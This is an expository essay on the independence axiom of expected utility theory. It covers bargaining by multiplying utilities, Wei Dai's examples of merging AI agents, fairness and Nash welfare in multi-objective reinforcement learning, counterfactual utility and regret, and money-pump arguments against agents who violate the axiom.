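The scale depends on which options are available. Without California, the lottery with the highest product gives Bob 2.75 and Alice 1.83, so a unit of Alice's utility counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of Bob's. With an 80 percent chance of California, it counts almost six times as much. Someone who thinks there is a fact about how much Alice's interests matter compared with Bob's will object that this fact should not depend on Bob's job prospects.

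### Merging agents with different goals

Long before Garrabrant's essays, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar problem about artificial agents. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AI systems might cooperate more effectively by merging than by trading. They would build a third AI and hand over their resources to it, which would reduce the need to bargain and enforce contracts. The obvious design for the new AI would maximise a weighted sum of the two original utility functions.

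A few weeks later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave a case in which this design fails. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and an even split or a destructive war would give both utility 0.

Suppose that after a merger, a plan to make paperclips would succeed with probability 0.90 and a plan to make staples with probability 0.91. If the merged AI gives the two original AIs' utilities equal weight, it will always make staples. The paperclip AI foresees this and refuses to merge. A coin toss between the two plans would give the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.45 and the staple AI 0.455, which both might accept. But a merged AI that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both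 plans. Weights that favour paperclips would only change which AI refuses. Exactly balanced weights would make the merged AI indifferent, so it could toss a coin, but the slightest new information would break the tie. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to obey standard decision theory, because two AIs that obey it may agree to merge only into one that doesn't.

The two AIs could instead toss a coin before the merger and build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. Each has the same chance of success as before, and the successor satisfies independence, so Dai's example doesn't show that mergers must produce agents that violate the axiom. This solution requires a coin that both sides trust and some way to stop the loser from backing out. The two AIs, taken as a pair, also still prefer the toss to either of its results, so their joint preferences violate independence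 even though the successor's do not.

Dai's other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe, and each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. The contents are worth 3 units of utility. Each attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units if kept. Separately, each AI would try its combination, because the attempt has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by its own beliefs. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45. An attempt would then have an expected utility of only 1.35, so the merged AI wouldn't try either combination. The original AIs would again refuse to merge.

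The online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes AI researcher Andrew Critch's proposal for parties who disagree in this way. The merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights shift over time towards the parties whose predictions turn out better. In effect, the parties bet influence over the agent's later decisions on their own beliefs.

### Compromises, payments and zero points

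A rule for settling a married couple's disagreements is arguably not a preference, because a couple isn't a person. Economists call such a rule a social choice function and don't expect every social choice function to behave like an individual's preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that satisfies the expected utility axioms and respects its members' unanimous preferences has to add their utilities. On this view, multiplying utilities may be a good way to reach a compromise, but calling it a kind of rationality is misleading.

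The point about the word is fair, but if an agent built to act for both Alice and Bob ranks lotteries by the product, its choices violate independence, whatever we call the ranking. Garrabrant also thinks that a single person can reasonably treat different kinds of desires as parties to a bargain.

Side payments are a stronger objection. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. They could then agree on Boston as the fallback, with Bob giving Alice 2.5 if the California job doesn't come through. Bob's expected utility would be 8.3 and Alice's 1.5, compared with 8.2 and 1.4 if the fallback is Atlanta. Choosing Atlanta is therefore wasteful, because both would be better off with Boston and the payment.

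If Alice and Bob can pay each other any amount, the product of their utilities is highest when they choose the option with the largest total and split the gains equally. Nash pointed this out for bargainers who have money. Where Alice and Bob live then depends only on the expected total, so they choose Boston with or without the chance of California and no longer violate independence.

Payments can make a great difference. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth pennies to her and millions of dollars to him. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives each of them half. If they can also pay each other, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice half of the money. (Whether she deserves that much is another matter.)

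Garrabrant answers that the example assumes efficient compensation is impossible, and that this is why it concerns such a big decision. Perhaps nothing Bob could offer would make up for a lifetime in the wrong city. That assumption is reasonable for a marriage but less obviously true of AI systems dividing up resources, since they might be able to settle many of their disagreements by payment.

The dependence on a zero point is harder to deal with. Adding 2 to all of Alice's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but Boston is now worth 12 and the coin toss only 10, so the couple no longer want to toss. If we add 5, Boston also becomes the better fallback, at 52.8 to 52.48, and the reversal disappears.

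This makes sense in a negotiation, where higher numbers for Alice mean that she would be worse off without a deal, so she has more to lose by refusing one and should expect to get less. It is much less attractive as a principle of fairness, because it favours whoever would lose least by walking away. The zero point also has to be low enough that nobody ends up below it. Otherwise, an option that harms both parties could score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

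Researchers sometimes choose the offset arbitrarily. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), which studies groups of learning agents, uses an offset of 5 to calculate each group's Nash welfare (the product or geometric mean of its members' utilities). A different offset could change which group has the highest Nash welfare.

### The order of averaging in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings it a high expected total reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning the reward is a list of numbers, one for each goal or user. Designers then need a welfare function to combine the totals, and they have to decide when to apply it:

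- Scalarised expected returns: average each user's total over all the ways a run could go, then apply the welfare function to the averages.
- Expected scalarised returns: apply the welfare function to the totals in each possible run, then average the results.

Averaging over outcomes before or after combining users' rewards gives the same result if the welfare function is a weighted sum, but not always if it is a product. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates this with two actions. The first is a gamble that gives 3 to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, and 0 to the other. The second gives each user 1 for certain. Averaging first makes the gamble worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the safe action worth 1. Averaging last makes the gamble worth 0, because one user always gets nothing, while the safe action is still worth 1.

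The survey recommends averaging first if the same users will go through many runs and their rewards accumulate, and averaging last if each run stands alone. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives similar advice, using the example of a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment.

But where rewards accumulate, an expected utility maximiser would mostly agree with averaging first. Suppose the agent acts twice and multiplies the users' final totals. Half the time, the gamble gives each user 3, for a product of 9. Otherwise one user gets nothing and the product is 0. The expected product is therefore 4.5, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 for the safe action. So the case for averaging first over many runs doesn't depend on giving up independence. Averaging first means valuing fair chances for their own sake only when the decision is one-off,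 and both works recommend averaging last in that case.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose expected Nash welfare for the same reason. They don't want to call a policy fair if it treats the users unfairly in every run and the unfairness evens out only on average.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view. They use a welfare function that gives the most weight to the worst-off user, and argue that maximising its expected value can't ensure fairness because the function isn't linear. But nonlinearity only explains why applying the function before averaging gives a different answer from applying it afterwards. It doesn't show which answer is fairer, and choosing between them means choosing between equal chances and equal results.

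Averaging first does make the best policy easier to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, even when actions have predictable results. The task includes the hard problem of allocating indivisible items among several people. If the agent averages first, it can give people shares of an item by drawing lots, and efficient methods can find the best policy.

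The agent may then have to act at random. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones by this standard, as the coin toss is for Alice and Bob. The practical guide warns that people won't always accept this. Patients would probably object if a system chose their medicines at random, and no average outcome, however good, could justify a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam and flooding the town below.

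*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses almost the same formula as Garrabrant's example. It studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and scores a probability distribution over the options by the product of the parties' expected rewards.

Much of the appeal of Nash welfare comes from uniqueness theorems. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) proposes four axioms for a fair objective and shows that only Nash welfare satisfies all of them. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) cites Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 theorem that Nash welfare is the only welfare function that meets the classical axioms of social choice without comparing one person's utility with another's. These theorems matter most to designers who have no common scale for their users' rewards, since those who have one can reasonably consider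 other functions.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider a family of welfare functions instead of choosing one. The family runs from the plain average through Nash welfare to the lowest utility, and they look for a small set of policies that includes a good one for each function. Their method works with either order of averaging. For each function, at least one of just three policies for a simulated health programme achieved at least 60 percent of the best achievable score.

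*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a simulated game called Clean Up, in which agents harvest apples. The training method with the largest harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare, 270, divided the harvest much more evenly and produced 1,353 apples, less than 4 percent fewer. Choosing by Nash welfare worked less well in another game, Commons Harvest, where it made some of the agents equal by reducing what they produced.

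Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, multiply utilities to generate consensus statements. Their system uses a language model to represent each participant in a debate, and takes the probability the model assigns to a statement as that participant's utility. It finds the lottery over statements with the highest product of the participants' expected utilities.

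That lottery guarantees that no group of participants could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements of its own choosing, and leave some members better off and none worse off. For example, if Alice assigned her half of the probability to Atlanta, she would get a utility of 1.5. Moving to Boston for certain gives her only 1, so it fails this test. The lottery with the highest product gives Boston a 7/12 chance and Alice a utility of 1.83.

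But people who want a consensus statement usually want one statement, not a lottery over several. To find one, Blair and Larson drop the product of utilities and search for the statement that leaves the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible.

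## Can every violation be removed by describing outcomes more finely?

Someone who chooses A and D in Allais's problem violates independence only if winning nothing is the same outcome in both choices. She may say it isn't. If she takes the long shot D and wins nothing, she was probably going to win nothing anyway. If she takes B and wins nothing, she has given up a sure million and may regret it. If she cares about this difference, these are two different outcomes, and each needs its own utility.

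Suppose plain nothing has utility 0, 1 million has 1, 5 million has 1.2, and "nothing, after passing up a sure million" has −2. Then:

- A: 1
- B: 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

She now chooses A and D while maximising expected utility. Independence holds because B and D no longer have a part in common. B has a 1 percent chance of the regretful outcome where D has plain nothing.

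The regret does have to be strong. If 5 million has utility v, the regretful outcome needs a utility below 11 − 10v. If v is 1.2, that utility must be below −1, so the regret must be worse than winning a million is good. If v is 2, it must be below −9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good.

Describing outcomes more finely also removes the violation in Diamond's coin toss. A planner can reasonably think it is worse for Bob to be passed over without a toss than to lose a fair one. Suppose giving the good directly to either person is worth 1, and either person winning it in a fair toss is worth 1.2. The toss is then worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. That is more than giving the good directly to either person, but no more than either of the toss's possible results, so an expected utility maximiser can prefer the toss.

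Describing outcomes more finely can be a legitimate way to remove a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that most contemporary authors let consequences include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to her. But it is hard to know how much detail to allow.

### Any ranking at all

Suppose someone ranks lotteries by a rule that gives each lottery L a value V(L). However strange the rule is, she maximises expected utility if outcomes are described finely enough. We can describe each result x of L as "x, as a result of L" and give it the utility V(L). Every possible result of L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is V(L).

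The philosopher John Broome raised this worry in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), using an example about transitivity. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home looks cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If we treat these as two different outcomes, the apparent cycle disappears. But if everyone may divide outcomes this way, whatever their preferences, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

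Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality would require them to be indifferent between outcomes when they have no good reason to prefer one. Both versions require a judgment about which differences it is rational to care about, and that judgment can't be derived from the axioms.

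Fairness passes this test quite easily, because Bob has a complaint if the planner passes him over. Regret is a harder case. Regretting a sensible gamble may be a mistake, but even mistaken regret hurts, and it is rational to avoid pain. To check whether the chooser is avoiding that pain, we can ask whether she would still take A if a pill would remove all regret afterwards. If she says yes, as Buchak's cautious agent would, painful feelings aren't her reason for choosing A and can't justify the new description.

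In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome turned this into an argument against moderate Humeans, who hold a view descended from David Hume's that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations are. They can't accept either of Broome's rules, since both count some individual preferences as irrational. So, Broome argued, they must admit that the axioms don't constrain practical choices at all.

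Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a reply by the philosopher James Dreier. Dreier would ask Maurice to compare going mountaineering with "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". If Maurice prefers staying at home in this comparison, Dreier thinks the distinction is real for him, even though he can never face that choice. Mamou objects that the test may rule out someone whose preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, such as a person who has the same cycle because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home.

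Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. That seems right, but it creates a problem for defenders of independence. They can't use the axiom to fault someone for choosing A and D until they have settled what she is allowed to care about.

### Value that depends on what could have happened

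In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) agree that the value of an outcome depends partly on what could have happened instead. They object that Broome has to add regret to the outcomes in one example and unfairness in the other, without explaining which feature of a lottery makes its result fair.

Their theory extends one by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of an option is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each is if the agent takes the option. In the extended version, each way things could turn out includes the actual world and also the worlds that would have been actual under other suppositions. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for Ann or Bob, a coin lands heads, and Bob gets it. There are two possibilities:

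- Ann would have got the kidney on tails.
- Bob would have got it on tails as well.

The actual events are the same, but someone who shares Diamond's view prefers the first possibility. Similarly, someone who chooses A and D thinks that winning nothing is worse if the other option would have guaranteed a win. Both preferences depend on an unrealised world, so one theory covers both. The theory still constrains preferences, because an option can't be better than every one of its possible outcomes, even when those outcomes include the unrealised worlds.

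Bradley and Stefánsson also find a gap in Samuelson's argument that heads can't affect the value of tails because only one of them happens. The argument supports at most the idea that only the actual world matters, which they call ethical actualism. Independence instead requires that the value of the result on heads not depend on the result on tails. After heads, a planner could care that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, but care about this equally whoever gets it on heads. She rejects ethical actualism, but her preferences can still satisfy independence.

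They also argue that expected utility theory makes implausible demands on beliefs. Their definition of expected utility requires that facts about what would have happened are independent of what did happen. But if a prize is in one of two boxes and you find yours empty, you learn that you would have won by choosing the other. This argument is less convincing, because their definition has to hold for every way of dividing up the possibilities. Savage would let the states of the world record where the prize is, which removes the difficulty.

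### Regret and the longer list of outcomes

Statisticians have a similar debate about medical decisions. A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a particular decision. A patient offered a new drug has two: whether she would survive with it, and whether she would survive without it. An ordinary utility function depends on the decision and its actual result, while a counterfactual utility function depends on the decision and all the potential outcomes. A doctor can use one to treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. (Some proposed goals for AI systems also refer to what would have happened, for instance if nobody had pressed a shutdown button.)

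Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that such preferences can be coherent. They consider probability distributions over a longer list that contains the decision, every potential outcome and any known characteristics of the person. Preferences over these distributions satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility function. This follows from applying the original theorem to the longer list. Getting back to ordinary utility requires another axiom, which says that the results of the options not taken are irrelevant.

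Koch and colleagues use the result to explain Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox. They borrow a formula from regret theory, which the economists David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in 1982. If an option pays y and the other would have paid z, its utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where λ is a positive number. Missing out on a sum lowers utility by more than beating the other option by the same sum raises it. If the two lotteries in each pair are separate draws and λ is 0.003, the values are:

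| Option | Average payment | Value with regret |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −820 |

In both choices, someone who goes for $4,000 has a 20 percent chance of ending up with nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000. In the first choice, the other option is a sure $3,000, and someone who takes it can miss out on $1,000 at most. In the second, it is a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and someone who takes it has a 15 percent chance of winning nothing when she could have had $4,000. So the agent takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20 percent chance of $4,000 in the second, as most people do.

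These numbers imply implausibly strong regret. With λ at 0.003, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. But the explanation also works with weaker regret. Suppose that missing out on $1,000 feels like losing $50, missing out on $3,000 like losing $1,500, and missing out on $4,000 like losing $2,500. The four values are then 2,960, 2,900, 372.50 and 500, and the choices are the same.

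These choices violate independence if we describe outcomes only by the money people receive. Including in the description which option the agent chose and what the other option would have paid removes the violation, because the second pair of options is then no longer the first pair mixed with the same chance of nothing.

Transitivity can also fail if we look only at what people receive. Koch and colleagues take three lotteries, each with three equally likely results: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. An agent wants only to do better than she would have done with the other option. The first lottery beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, so her choices form a cycle. As in Maurice's defence, the longer list removes the cycle by treating "the first lottery instead of the second" and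 "the first lottery instead of the third" as different things.

Another approach is to let the utility of each option depend on the whole set of lotteries, including any that aren't on offer. Choices from a fixed set are then always transitive, but they can still violate independence. In one example, a sure prize has a value of 3/4, a one-in-four chance of the prize has a value of 5/8, and an even chance has a value of 1/2. The even chance is a mixture of the other two, so by independence it should be better than the one-in-four chance, but its value is lower.

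### Russian roulette and bail

Koch and colleagues were responding to an example in Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024). A player has to fire a six-chamber gun with one bullet at herself, but may switch to a seven-chamber gun with one bullet. Switching lowers her risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If what would happen with one gun is independent of what would happen with the other, switching saves her life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills her with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it, switching scores 6/42 − 10/42, which is negative, so she should keep the more dangerous gun.

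Koch and colleagues reply that choosing the option with the lower success rate can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose that 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would if a judge set cash bail. On the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14 percent of cases and causes one in about 12 percent. A judge who cares more about harm caused by the state than about crimes it fails to prevent could reasonably choose release.

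The judge's choice is reasonable, but justifying it doesn't require counterfactual utility. Bail raises the share who avoid rearrest by only 1/42, so a judge who sees even a small harm in imposing it on anyone would also choose release. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility function that assigns disutility to the decision itself can favour the option with the worse success rate.

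The advice depends on what would have happened to the same person under both decisions, which nobody can observe. If everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also have died with the six-chamber gun, switching saves 1/42 of players and kills none. The death rates are the same as before, but now the player should switch. Imai and Koch showed in earlier work that only additive utilities, which have a separate term for each potential outcome, avoid this dependence in every population. With two options, an additive utility always leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility, but with three or more it may not.

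Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed keeping the asymmetry but treating each player's potential outcomes as random. In effect, their method compares her chance of survival with each gun, 6/7 against 5/6, and implies that she should switch. Koch and colleagues object that the original utilities were defined only for life and death, and there are many ways to extend them to the chances in between. One natural formula implies that she should switch, while another, equally faithful to the original, implies that she should stay.

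They also show that the proposal violates independence even on the longer list. Suppose the player has switched guns. In situation P the switch saved her, which is worth 0.5, and in situation Q it killed her, which is worth 0. If P has a 40 percent chance and Q a 60 percent chance, she has a 40 percent chance of surviving with the new gun and would have had a 60 percent chance with the old one. The new gun is then the worse one, so this mixture is worth 0, the same as Q for certain. But P is better than Q, so independence requires the mixture to be better than Q too.

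In a reply, *The Application Matters* (2026), Mikhaeil accepts that intuitions about Russian roulette may not carry over to other decisions, but doubts that "do no harm" describes a utility function in medicine. In the Hippocratic writings, the principle concerns a doctor's commitment to each patient, and modern ethics leaves the weighing of risks partly to the patient. In a 2026 blog post about the new paper, Gelman wrote more bluntly that he had never thought the concept of regret in decision theory made sense.

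Koch and colleagues have answered the charge of incoherence, but they let decision-makers choose the utilities and the list of outcomes. Broome's question about which differences it is rational to care about therefore remains open.

### What the axiom still rules out

Independence does rule things out if we fix the allowed descriptions before looking at anyone's choices. How much it rules out depends on the descriptions:

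- If only money counts, it rules out both the Allais pattern and its reverse.
- If people may also care about having passed up a sure amount, and this can only make winning nothing worse, it allows the Allais pattern but still rules out the reverse.
- If people may care about what the other option would have paid, the answer depends on how the draws are connected.

The agent's choice can depend on how the tickets are drawn. Suppose one ticket decides both of Kahneman and Tversky's long shots, so that tickets 1 to 20 win $4,000 under one option and tickets 1 to 25 win $3,000 under the other. With the milder regrets above, the options are now worth 725 and 740, so the agent takes the chance of $3,000 and the Allais pattern disappears. This prediction, which an experimenter could test, holds for any regret of this kind, because the second choice is now the first one with added tickets that pay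 nothing under either option.

Allais's own problem is also often presented with shared tickets, and then this kind of regret can't explain it, because the two options pay the same on the 89 tickets they have in common and leave nothing to regret there. The explanation has to be that the chooser passed up a guarantee, as Bradley and Stefánsson assume. But that can't account for the reverse pattern, which was common in Jain and Nielsen's experiment.

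Koch and colleagues' theorem is far more permissive. It lets the utility depend in any way on which option the agent chose, so she may rank the options in a single situation however she likes. The axiom constrains her only across situations. If she prefers one option to another in each of two situations, she must also prefer it when a coin decides which situation she is in. To determine her utilities fully, we would also have to ask her about policies that nobody could carry out, such as giving a drug to exactly those patients whom it would save.

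### Outcomes that belong to one lottery

Finer descriptions also create a problem for the theorems. Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If "Bob loses a fair toss" is an outcome, some option must produce it for certain, but a toss that Bob is certain to lose isn't fair. Likewise, some option must lead to "nothing, after passing up a sure million" even when no sure million was on offer.

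The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension in Savage's theory. The sure-thing principle is plausible only if outcomes include everything that matters, but the more they include, the more nonsensical options the theory requires the agent to rank. If we leave those options out, there may be too few preferences left to prove Savage's representation theorem. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because the agent ranks only what she considers possible, but her preferences may then fit more than one set of probabilities.

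Bradley and Stefánsson also avoid it, by keeping the unrealised worlds separate from the description of the actual one. Including them in it could produce contradictions, because the description of an unrealised world might not match what happens in that world. But their account of the kidney case needs more detail to capture *fair* chances, because "Ann would have got the kidney on tails" is just as true if the coin lands tails only once in a hundred tosses. We could describe the draw as a hundred tickets and let the value of Bob's winning depend on how many would have given Ann the kidney, but then the outcome contains her probability of winning.

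The couple in Garrabrant's example prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta as a fallback if Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job in California. Letting their utilities depend on whether he gets the offer doesn't help, because he has no offer whenever they end up in Boston or Atlanta. The utilities would have to depend on how likely the offer had been. "Atlanta, after an 80 percent chance of California" can occur only in a lottery with exactly that chance, and a 70 percent chance would need another outcome with another utility. Independence would then hold only because lotteries with different chances of California had no outcomes in common. It is more informative to say that the couple violate the axiom and to ask whether that harms them.

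## Can an agent that violates independence be made to lose for certain?

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows the whole series in advance. Being open to a money pump seems to be a sign that something is wrong with her preferences.

The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges her $20 each time she trades her contract for one she prefers. After three trades she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer. This pump is crude because a candidate who knew that exactly three offers were coming could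 take the first trade and refuse the second.

An agent can violate independence without having circular preferences. Buchak's formula gives every lottery a single number, so preferences that follow it are always transitive. To exploit such an agent, a dealer needs a lottery that unfolds in stages, so that he can make an offer between stages.

### A pump built from the Allais gambles

Suppose an agent has the risk function p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 2 for 5 million. As before, she values A, the sure million, at 1 and B at 0.9901. B's payout depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn. Tickets 1 to 89 pay a million, tickets 90 to 99 pay 5 million, and ticket 100 pays nothing.

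The agent holds B, and a dealer makes two offers. (The fees are in units of utility, and each lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount.)

1. Before the draw, she can swap B for A for a fee of 0.005.
2. The dealer then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 89. If it is, she can swap her million for what B would now give her, a 10/11 chance of 5 million, for a fee of 0.1.

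Before the draw, A less the fee is worth 0.995 to her, which is more than B. If the number is above 89, the chance of 5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will gladly pay 0.1 to exchange a million for it. Her three possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Buy A and keep it | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
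| Buy A, then swap back | 0.995 | 1.895 | −0.105 | 0.982 |

If she follows her preferences at each offer, she ends up with B minus the fees, so she is worse off than if she had kept B, whichever ticket comes up. The dealer takes no risk because he hands back the same gamble he took from her.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Whether she falls for this depends on how she plans. A *naive* chooser picks the best plan in the table without asking whether she will stick to it. She buys A, intending to keep it. If the number is above 89, she changes her mind and pays again.

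A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last choice, a method called backward induction. She knows that if she bought A, she would then accept the swap, so she can't count on keeping A. Her remaining options are to keep B, worth 0.990, or to buy A and swap back, worth 0.982, so she refuses the first offer and loses nothing.

A *resolute* chooser buys A and then turns down the swap because that was her plan, even though by then she values the swap at 1.55 and keeping the million at only 0.995.

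An agent with foresight can avoid this pump, but the dealer can design another for such agents. Suppose the agent starts with A. The dealer tells her that if the ticket number is above 89, he will offer to swap her million for the 10/11 chance of 5 million, free of charge. If she pays him 0.005 now, he will never make the offer.

The sophisticated chooser knows that she would accept the swap and end up with B, worth 0.9901. Paying the dealer to withhold the offer leaves her with 0.995, so she pays. Whichever ticket comes up, she has a million less the fee, when she could have had the whole million by turning down the swap.

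The other two choosers do better this time. The naive chooser plans to keep A, so it sees no reason to pay, but it takes the swap if the dealer offers it. The resolute chooser keeps the million and pays nothing.

| | Starts with B | Starts with A |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ends with B less the fees | Ends with B, pays nothing |
| Sophisticated | Keeps B | Pays 0.005 to keep A |
| Resolute | Pays 0.005 for A and keeps it | Keeps A, pays nothing |
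| Expected utility maximiser | Keeps B | Ends with B, pays nothing |

The expected utility maximiser in the last row has the same utilities. She values B at 1.09, so she prefers B to A from the beginning and has no reason to avoid the swap.

Gustafsson counts the sophisticated chooser as exploited by the dealer because she knowingly pays for something she would have had if she had refused every offer. Paying is sensible given what she expects herself to do, but she could have refused them all, in the sense that she could have formed the intention to do so and carried it out.

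The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has argued that the better plan is not really available to such an agent, because she can't make her later self follow it. Gustafsson replies that the payment may well be rational, but that the argument is against her preferences, which are the only reason her later self won't follow the plan.

When the sophisticated chooser starts with B, she also misses out, because she would rather have paid a small fee for A. Gustafsson has good reason not to count this as exploitation. People with sensible preferences can avoid paying for what they already have, but they can't always avoid missing out. For example, a dealer might make you an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, but take everything back and charge a penalty if you never stop. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by going one step further.

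### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988, which doesn't involve a dealer. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events with consequences at the tips. Hammond considers a rule that picks out the acceptable options at every choice in every tree. The rule may accept several options, but it must always accept at least one. He then assumes the following:

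- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape.
- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the consequences.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.
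- State independence: if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to her choice.

Hammond uses the first three to derive a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility. State independence matters only for events without given probabilities. In that case it also yields the agent's own probabilities, provided that the same consequences are possible in every state and at least three of them differ in value.

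Hammond's consequentialism combines two ideas. The consequences can be lotteries, so it implies that the agent doesn't care how many stages a lottery has. It also implies that she ends up where she would have gone if she had settled everything in a single choice at the start, because that single choice is itself a tree with the same achievable consequences. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, a 1990 book by the philosopher Edward McClennen, likewise breaks the argument into separate conditions, and its chapter *Consequentialist Constructions* argues that Hammond's framework is closely related to them. For the independence axiom, three premises do the work:

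- Carrying out plans: the agent does what the best plan from the start would have her do.
- Separability: her choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. This is Hammond's consistency. (Many economists now call it "consequentialism", which was Hammond's name for something else.)
- Indifference to stages: the agent reduces compound lotteries, so only the final chances matter.

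To derive independence, suppose she prefers X to Y. With probability p she will get to choose between them, and otherwise she gets Z.

1. If she gets to choose, Z is no longer possible. By separability, she takes X, as she would if Z had never been in the picture.
2. Since she carries out the best plan from the start, "take X if I get the choice" must have been better than "take Y if I get the choice".
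3. By indifference to stages, these plans are as good as simple lotteries with the same chances. So she prefers a p chance of X, otherwise Z, to a p chance of Y, otherwise Z.

That is the independence axiom. Now let X be the 10/11 chance of 5 million, let Y and Z both be a sure million, and let p be 0.11. Our agent prefers X to Y, so the argument implies that she should prefer B to A. She doesn't, so she must violate one of the three premises.

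Everyone who chooses A and D is in a similar position. After a number above 89, the remaining choice is the same whether the other tickets would have paid a million or nothing. A separable chooser with a definite preference therefore makes the same choice in both cases, which gives her B and D or A and C over the whole draw, but never A and D. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018) describes an agent called Frieda with the opposite problem from ours. She would take the sure million after a number above 89, so she can't trust herself to go through with D and would pay in advance to commit herself to it.

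The naive and the sophisticated chooser both reject the premise about carrying out plans. The naive chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and then abandons it. The sophisticated chooser adopts only a plan she will carry out, which means giving up the one she ranked best at the start. The resolute chooser rejects separability.

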